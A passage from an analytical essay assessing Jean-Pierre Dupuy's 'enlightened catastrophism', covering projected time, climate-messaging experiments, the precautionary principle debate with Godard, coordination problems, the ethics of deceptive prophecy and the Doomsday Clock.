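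The question is a good one, but answering it does not require projected time. The islanders' decline had no single day of catastrophe, so a prophet would have had no event to announce.

The essay then uses a fable from the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot to discuss declines that end suddenly. A sailor crosses a stretch of water in thick fog and cannot see the far shore until it is less than a day away. The region contains ponds, lakes and oceans, and their sizes follow a fractal distribution, in which very large ones are far more common than in a bell curve. Suppose that half of the waters that take at least ten days to cross take at least twenty, and that the same doubling holds for any other number of days. After ten days without seeing land, the sailor has an even chance of sailing for at least ten more, and after a hundred days, an even chance of sailing for at least a hundred more. The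 sailor therefore has the most reason to think the shore is far away just before it appears.

Dupuy applies this to financial bubbles, to the fraudster Bernard Madoff and to faith in technology. It is an excellent account of complacency, but it competes with his original diagnosis from 2002, that people fail to act because they do not believe what they know. The sailor believes exactly what the evidence supports and is still taken by surprise. Dupuy also writes here that a bubble is certain to burst and only the date is unknown, so he too is willing to call some catastrophes certain.

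In one respect, a gradual catastrophe suits the mathematics of projected time better than a nuclear war, because its severity can vary. Suppose the world would warm by 4 degrees if nobody issued a forecast, and each degree in the forecast prompts enough effort to prevent 0.6 degrees. A forecast of *x* degrees then results in *f*(*x*) = 4 − 0.6*x* degrees of warming. The fixed point is 2.5 degrees, since that forecast prevents 1.5 degrees and comes true. The Jonas paradox disappears, because the forecaster can announce serious damage and be right.

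But this is hardly what Dupuy wanted. People who heard the true forecast would do just enough to end up with 2.5 degrees of warming, while a false forecast of 4 degrees would lead them to limit it to 1.6 degrees. For a gradual harm, projected time can produce an accurate prophecy, but an ordinary warning, which does not have to come true, may prevent more of the damage.

### A catastrophe already under way

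Gillouard responds by no longer placing the catastrophe in the future. He compares catastrophist thinkers by when they think it happens and whether they think people can avoid it. Besides Jonas, Dupuy and the collapsologists, he considers two less familiar cases. In a 2018 essay, the philosopher and psychoanalyst Pierre-Henri Castel assumes that the last human being is closer to him in time than Christopher Columbus is. Simone Weil predicted in 1934 that modern society would collapse, perhaps within decades and perhaps only after centuries.

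| Thinker | When it happens | Can people avoid it? | Gillouard's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | In the future | Yes | The prospect moves only people who already accept a duty to future generations |
| Dupuy | In the future | No, but they can keep postponing it | The theory brings back several possible futures and does not fit gradual damage |
| Servigne and Stevens | Soon, or just beginning | No, but they can soften it | People prepare for their own survival and neglect those already suffering |
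| Castel | Now | No, and humanity will die out | Certainty about the end may lead to resignation or selfishness |
| Weil | Now | No, and nobody knows when it will end | She gives up on reforming existing institutions |

Gillouard concludes that the prospect of catastrophe motivates people most when they see the catastrophe as inescapable and already under way, but its outcome as uncertain. They can then fear for living people instead of imagined descendants, and still hope. He adds that the prospect motivates only those who already recognise a duty to act.

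This avoids fatalism without a new theory of time, because only the present damage is settled. It also answers an objection to collapsology from the historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz. In *De-intellectualising Criticism is Fundamental to Moving Forward* (Fressoz, 2025), an interview first published in 2018, he calls collapsology an ecology of the rich, since a farmer in Bangladesh threatened by rising water has little reason to worry about a shortage of rare metals for electric cars.

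Michaël Foessel, another French philosopher, objects to catastrophism in general. In *L'apocalypse qui vient*, Lourme (2013) summarises Foessel's 2012 book as arguing that people who treat a coming end as certain deprive the present of its value, and that they leave citizens no real choice because the only options are survival and the end. This is a strong objection to Cochet, but a weaker one to Gillouard, who leaves the outcome open, and to Dupuy's later idea that a group sets its own future by convention.

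Gillouard has little evidence about what moves people to act. His best case is Weil, who expected collapse and worked against oppression until her death. Her life shows that expecting collapse need not lead to resignation, but she was too unusual to show how it affects most people.

### Do warnings of doom move people?

In a favourable review, Childs suggests that Dupuy's model could break the paralysis over climate change. That is an empirical claim, and there is some evidence about the effect of alarming messages.

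One historical case suggests that exaggerating a threat can prompt action without presenting the catastrophe as fixed. Catherine Larrère recalls that French foresters in the late nineteenth century warned that an axe in the forest could cause a flood. Raphaël Larrère adds that they compressed a slow process into a sudden threat to frighten the state into acting, and that they succeeded when the state passed laws to replant the mountains.

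The largest experiment, reported by Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, is more discouraging. It tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One presented facts about the effects of climate change in a deliberately gloomy style. It raised people's willingness to share climate information by about 12 per cent, more than any other intervention. Participants could also do a tedious task, checking pages of numbers, to have real trees planted. None of the interventions got them to do more of this task, and several got them to do less.

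In *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025) tested the same interventions on 3,055 people in six countries, with a more careful measure of effort. In each of 24 rounds, participants could rest and earn a small donation for charity, or click boxes rapidly to earn a larger one. Half the rounds benefited a climate charity and half a food charity, so the researchers could tell whether an intervention increased concern for the climate in particular.

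Two interventions, neither of them the gloomy message, had consistent positive effects. One made the effects of climate change feel closer, and the other presented climate action as patriotic and as a way to protect people's way of life. All the interventions may look more effective than they are, because the researchers excluded nearly half of the people who reached the task, many of them for missing too many rounds.

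The first intervention's success gives some support to Dupuy's diagnosis, since it suggests that people do more when a danger seems real to them. But neither experiment tests projected time, because neither asked people to regard a catastrophe as fixed, and both measured effects soon after a brief message. A direct test would give two groups the same facts and compare what they did over the following months. One group would receive an ordinary warning, and the other would hear about the disaster as Anders's Noah describes it, as something that will already have happened.

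## Can it guide policy? Precaution, coordination and candour

French environmental law already included the precautionary principle when Dupuy's book came out. The loi Barnier of 1995 had introduced it, calling for "effective and proportionate" measures against uncertain dangers at an economically acceptable cost. Dupuy thought this rule was inadequate for the catastrophes he feared, which raises the question of whether his own doctrine would serve a government better.

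### Dupuy's case against precaution

In the 2005 Stanford paper, Dupuy argues that the precautionary principle mistakes the kind of uncertainty people face. An official French report had assigned prevention to known risks and precaution to hypothetical ones. The economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes drew a similar distinction in 1921 between risk, which has measurable probabilities, and uncertainty, which has none. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive probabilities from a person's own choices. Analysts could then treat a guess like a measured frequency, and Dupuy complains that precaution became little more than cost-benefit analysis.

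He thinks this approach fails for ecosystems, which can absorb damage for a long time and then collapse at a threshold, with no warning until it is too late. The calculation always permits more damage while the threshold is far off, because the damage seems harmless. He says the calculation is meaningless near the threshold, because people must not cross it whatever the benefit.

That last step goes too far. Suppose biologists know that a lake will collapse at some level of pollution between 50 and 150 tonnes a year, and consider every level in that range equally likely. The lake has survived 100 tonnes. If farms raise the figure to 110, the chance of collapse is 10 in 50, or 20 per cent, and the local council can weigh that risk against the value of the extra crops. Dupuy could answer that this result depends on an even spread that the biologists invented. But the council still has to make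 a decision about the farms, and he gives it no other way to make one.

Dupuy's next objection concerns moral luck, the idea that chance can affect how we should judge what someone did. If two thirds of the balls in an urn are black, you should bet on black, and drawing a white ball does not show that you bet badly. But he argues that moral judgement can depend on the outcome. If a man drives home drunk and skids across a pedestrian crossing, we judge him far more harshly if a child is on it than if it is empty, though his decision was the same. Dupuy also uses Bernard Williams's example of a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family for Tahiti and could be justified only by later success. He thinks humanity has made a similar gamble with technology.

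The examples are good, but a judgement that has to wait for the outcome cannot help anyone decide beforehand. The driver can avoid killing a child by not driving drunk, and he could reach the same decision by calculating probabilities. Dupuy replies that we can at least foresee that our descendants will judge us by the outcome, and act so that they never have to say "too late". That is a reason to give great weight to irreversible damage, which the precautionary principle already does.

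Dupuy considers disbelief the most important objection to the precautionary principle. Before anyone spoke of precaution, he says, governments did not practise prevention either, but waited for the catastrophe. He sees "no uncertainty here, or very little", and says that what there is serves as an excuse for inaction. This is in tension with his first objection, that the uncertainty is too deep for any research to remove. He could reconcile the two by saying that disaster is certain but its date and form are not. Even so, if officials do use uncertainty as an excuse, a rule against doing so is worth having. French authorities had been slow to act on asbestos and contaminated blood, and defenders of the principle cited such cases when they campaigned to put it in the constitution.

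### Godard's defence of proportion

The economist Olivier Godard, who also worked at the École Polytechnique, defended the precautionary principle against Dupuy. In *Le principe de précaution n'est pas un catastrophisme*, Godard (2006) argues that precaution requires authorities to take potential threats into account early but keep their measures provisional and proportionate. He distinguishes this from a rule of abstention, under which nobody could sell a product until they had proved it safe. He finds the various forms of catastrophism inconsistent, and gives particular attention to Jonas and Dupuy.

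Godard had already set out an argument against Jonas in a lecture of March 2002, which appeared in Godard and Lagadec (2003), *Crises et précaution*. It runs as follows:

1. Jonas forbids any action that might end humanity, whatever its benefits and however improbable that outcome. He applies this rule only to actions with apocalyptic potential, so people must be able to tell which actions those are.
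2. Either no actions have this potential, or a few do, or many do, or all do. If none do, the rule never applies. If all do, it forbids everything and cannot help anyone choose.
3. In the two middle cases the rule could work, but Jonas also holds that science will never be able to foresee all the distant effects of technology.
4. People therefore cannot be certain that any given action is harmless. If they must treat every action they cannot clear as apocalyptic, the middle cases collapse into the one where all actions are forbidden.

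Godard calls this "levelling down to the worst". The fourth step requires more certainty than Jonas needs. We have good evidence that a century of burning coal is more dangerous than painting a fence, even though we cannot prove that painting the fence is safe. But people who sort actions by the strength of the evidence are doing what Godard recommends.

The argument does not apply directly to Dupuy, who proposes no rule of abstention and relies on expert advice to choose which catastrophes to consider. But a similar problem arises when two catastrophes call for opposite policies. Nuclear power stations reduce carbon emissions, but they can melt down. A minister who regards both a ruined climate and a nuclear accident as fixed parts of the future has no reason to prefer one policy to the other. To choose, she has to judge how likely and how bad each outcome is, but Dupuy denies that probabilities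 apply to such events.

Dupuy also reasonably objects that nobody can say which measure is proportionate to the damage without knowing how grave it will be. In European practice, officials consider the gravity of the suspected damage, the strength of the evidence and the cost of each option, then choose anything from monitoring to a ban. These considerations do not always settle the matter. In January 2008 France suspended the cultivation of MON 810, a genetically modified maize, while Germany had allowed farmers to grow it provided its effects were monitored. But the precautionary principle does give officials a range of measures to debate.

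Godard also warns of an involuntary catastrophism, in which people look only at potential damage and take every unrefuted hypothesis equally seriously. Some French courts soon provided an example in 2008 and 2009, when they ordered telephone companies to take down mobile phone masts, although nobody had shown that radio waves within the legal limits harmed health. The judges reasoned that because experts could not rule out harm, the risk was certain.

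Dupuy ridicules the same mistake. In *Penser les évènements extrêmes* (2010), he points out that nobody has proved that God is not a bloodthirsty tiger, so a cautious person should presumably guard against it. In his view, the precautionary principle went wrong at the outset by starting from what people do not know instead of from the enormity of the stakes. But the stakes would also be enormous if God were a bloodthirsty tiger. We ignore that possibility because there is no evidence for it, so Dupuy needs a test of evidence as much as Godard does.

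The same article's maxim for prudence is that the more objective reasons people have to be optimistic, the more they should be on their guard. This is sound advice for a banker in a long boom, but as a general rule it provides no way to decide how much to spend on precautions or when to stop. A health agency that grew more alarmed after every year without an epidemic, for example, could never reduce its budget.

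### Why he gave up the word "precaution"

Dupuy saw value in some of the work done under the name of precaution. In *Les rêves de la raison*, his preface to a collection on the subject, Dupuy (2004) praises the contributors for keeping the word "precaution" and trying to rebuild the idea from scratch. He says he lacked their courage. He judged the cause lost and instead chose "catastrophism", a label that moderate advocates of precaution had used to dismiss Jonas's followers as irrational.

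He abandoned the word "risk" for a similar reason. By his definition, a risk requires a possible harm, some degree of likelihood and a group of people whose welfare measures the harm. The US National Science Foundation had announced that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms, would bring about a change of civilisation. Dupuy replies that nobody can say whether such a change would be good or bad, how likely it is, or how to add up its effects. Yet world trade rules make it hard for a state to oppose an innovation unless it can show a danger to something like health or the environment. People who fear that a technology will change how humans see themselves therefore have to present their worry as a risk.

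He is right that this leaves important questions out of the debate, but "catastrophism" is no better a name for them. A change that might turn out to be good is not a catastrophe, so there is no point in asking people to treat it as a fixed disaster.

### Who would join the shared future?

Enlightened catastrophism also requires many people to act together. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas raised this difficulty early, in *From incredulity to action* (*Esprit*, 2008). As Shores reports in *Diabolical Diagramming*, Pelopidas objects that Dupuy never translates his ideas into politics, and that readers who see how hard the doctrine would be to implement may do nothing and hope for good luck. Pelopidas adds that people might need to live through a terrible catastrophe, which is what they wanted to avoid, before they could fear the next one enough.

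Dupuy concedes, in a line that Shores quotes, that "enlightened doomsaying is not a blueprint for political action". That would be a fair defence if his work were purely theoretical, but he defends projected time on the ground that it is useful, and its intended use is to get people to act.

Shores develops the political objection that Dupuy expects people to coordinate on a shared picture of the future, but those who profit from fossil fuels have little reason to share it, and some may plan to use the profits to shelter themselves. Shores retells a story by the American writer Douglas Rushkoff, whom five wealthy men had asked to speak about the future of technology. One of them was building an underground bunker, and the men spent the next hour discussing how to control their armed guards once money became worthless.

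Believing in the catastrophe led these men to prepare an escape. A simple model shows why this is a problem for Dupuy. Suppose that ten countries can each cut their emissions at a cost of 3, and that every cut is worth 1 to each country. If they all cut, each gains 10 − 3 = 7, compared with 0 if none do. But a country that doesn't cut while the other nine do gains 9. Suppose also that one country sells oil, so its own cut costs 9, and that it can shelter itself so well that each cut is worth only 0.5 to it. If all ten cut, it ends up with 5 − 9 = −4, so its government could be entirely convinced that disaster was coming and still prefer that no country cut.

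The French Plan never faced this difficulty, because the steelmaker and the carmaker both gained by acting as it projected. Disbelief may be one obstacle to climate action, but conflicting interests would remain even if it disappeared. Governments deal with such conflicts through treaties, taxes and compensation, which projected time does not replace.

Shores's alternative draws on the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze. He keeps the idea of a branching future and suggests that weaker groups disrupt the fossil fuel industry in ways that might spread, much as the painter Francis Bacon threw paint at a canvas and reworked the picture around the result. As an example, he mentions Extinction Rebellion activists' advice on blocking roads in ways that win the sympathy of delayed drivers. Shores is realistic about opposition, but he declines to propose specific actions and, like Dupuy, offers no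 detailed plan.

### Can the ruse be public?

People who share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe might still object to how the prophet persuades them. In *L'Horloge de la fin du monde*, Defilippi (2021) quotes a passage from Dupuy's 2002 book in which he proposes that people act *as if* they were facing a fate, so that they can better avert it. Dupuy says the prophet is using a ruse that works best when the audience is unaware of it.

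A minister who tells voters that a war is fixed, hoping that they will prevent it, misleads them about what she believes, which is an uncomfortable position for a democrat. Immanuel Kant proposed that a policy is unjust if it could succeed only by staying secret. Voters who discover the ruse will also be less likely to believe the next warning.

In Dupuy's democratic version, the group acts as its own prophet. Everyone knows that people themselves will bring about the announced future, as with the traffic forecasts he cites, so hardly anyone feels deceived.

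This works for the French Plan because the planners wanted their forecast to come true and could say so openly. But a group that prophesies its own ruin must also know that it is doing so to prevent that ruin. Once everyone knows this, they have reason to expect that the ruin can be avoided, and the prophecy becomes an ordinary warning.

A group that tries to deceive itself is like a woman who sets her watch five minutes fast so that she won't miss her train. The trick may work for a few mornings, but she soon subtracts the five minutes automatically. A group could keep up its ruse only by not thinking about it too closely, which is difficult when parliaments and newspapers are debating it.

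The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek endorsed Dupuy's proposal in *A Modest Plea for Enlightened Catastrophism*, a 2012 essay for the Australian broadcaster ABC. He had described the method in his book *First as Tragedy, Then as Farce* (2009). In his account, we should accept the catastrophe as our fate, imagine ourselves living after it, identify what people could have done to prevent it, and then do those things now.

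J. V. Smyth replied in 2014 with the essay "Are Ruses Necessary to Evade Catastrophe?" Žižek's version suggests that they are not, because people can carry out his exercise knowing what it is for. The American psychologist Gary Klein recommends something similar to businesses. In what he calls a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists the reasons. The list can be useful even if nobody believes in the failure. But the exercise depends on what people *could have* done, which means it relies on the unrealised possibilities that projected time excludes. It therefore keeps the most practical part of Dupuy's idea without his theory of time.

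### From the planning commission to the Doomsday Clock

Dupuy had access to the officials who might have used his doctrine. According to a note in the paperback edition of *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2004), he presented a first version of the text on 1 March 2001 at the French planning commission, which Massé had once run. He spoke at the opening of a seminar on risk that the commission organised with the environment and economy ministries. Dupuy also sat on the Conseil général des Mines, a state advisory council, and on the ethics and precaution committee of INRA, the national institute for agricultural research.

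France nevertheless gave the precautionary principle constitutional force in the Environmental Charter, which President Jacques Chirac promulgated on 1 March 2005. The Charter requires the authorities to assess risks and adopt "provisional and proportionate" measures, the two conditions that Godard stresses. Dupuy had ridiculed a draft of the Charter for its phrase "certain risk of damage", but he said he had no fixed opinion on whether the principle belonged in the constitution.

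Reviewers were kinder. Benjamin Delannoy, reviewing the 2002 book for *Futuribles*, a French journal of futures studies, called it essential reading. He connected Dupuy with the social critic Ivan Illich, who inspired Dupuy's view that our model of development contains the causes of its own destruction. Twenty years later, Childs found little to criticise in the English translation, but wanted a clearer account of how natural, human-caused and hybrid catastrophes differ.

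The distinction matters for policy more than Childs suggests. People can treat an earthquake as fixed and still strengthen their houses, much as Anders's carpenter helped with the ark, but they want to prevent a nuclear war altogether. A flood made worse by global warming combines the two, so a government has to decide how much to spend on flood walls and how much on cutting emissions.

Defilippi makes the most ambitious claim for the doctrine's practical use, calling the Doomsday Clock a successful example of enlightened catastrophism. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published the clock since 1947, with midnight standing for the end of civilisation. The artist Martyl Langsdorf first set it at seven minutes to midnight because that looked right to her. The *Bulletin* moved it to two minutes to midnight in 1953, after American and Soviet thermonuclear tests, back to seventeen minutes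 in 1991, and to 100 seconds in 2020.

Defilippi gives three reasons for the comparison. The clock is meant to close the gap between knowing about a danger and believing in it, it uses fear to serve reason, and it makes people look at the present from the standpoint of the end. The first two are convincing. Eugene Rabinowitch, who co-founded the *Bulletin*, wanted to "frighten men into rationality", an aim Dupuy could have stated himself.

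The comparison with projected time is much weaker, because the hands can move backwards. In 1991, after the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to reduce strategic weapons, the *Bulletin* moved them back to show that the danger had receded. A clock that people can turn back presents midnight as a possibility, as in occurring time. The clock also involves no ruse, since the *Bulletin* publishes its reasons whenever it moves the hands.

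Defilippi's main evidence that the clock has succeeded is that others have copied it. In September 2020, artists in Manhattan turned a large public clock into a countdown to irreversible warming, set to reach zero around the start of 2028. This shows that the image has spread, but not that it has changed any government's decisions. Defilippi calls for more research into its cultural impact. He also worries about a "despotic" catastrophism, in which the powerful use a countdown to justify sacrificing individual freedom to collective survival. A fixed deadline would suit that purpose better than a clock that can go backwards, because it leaves less time for debate.
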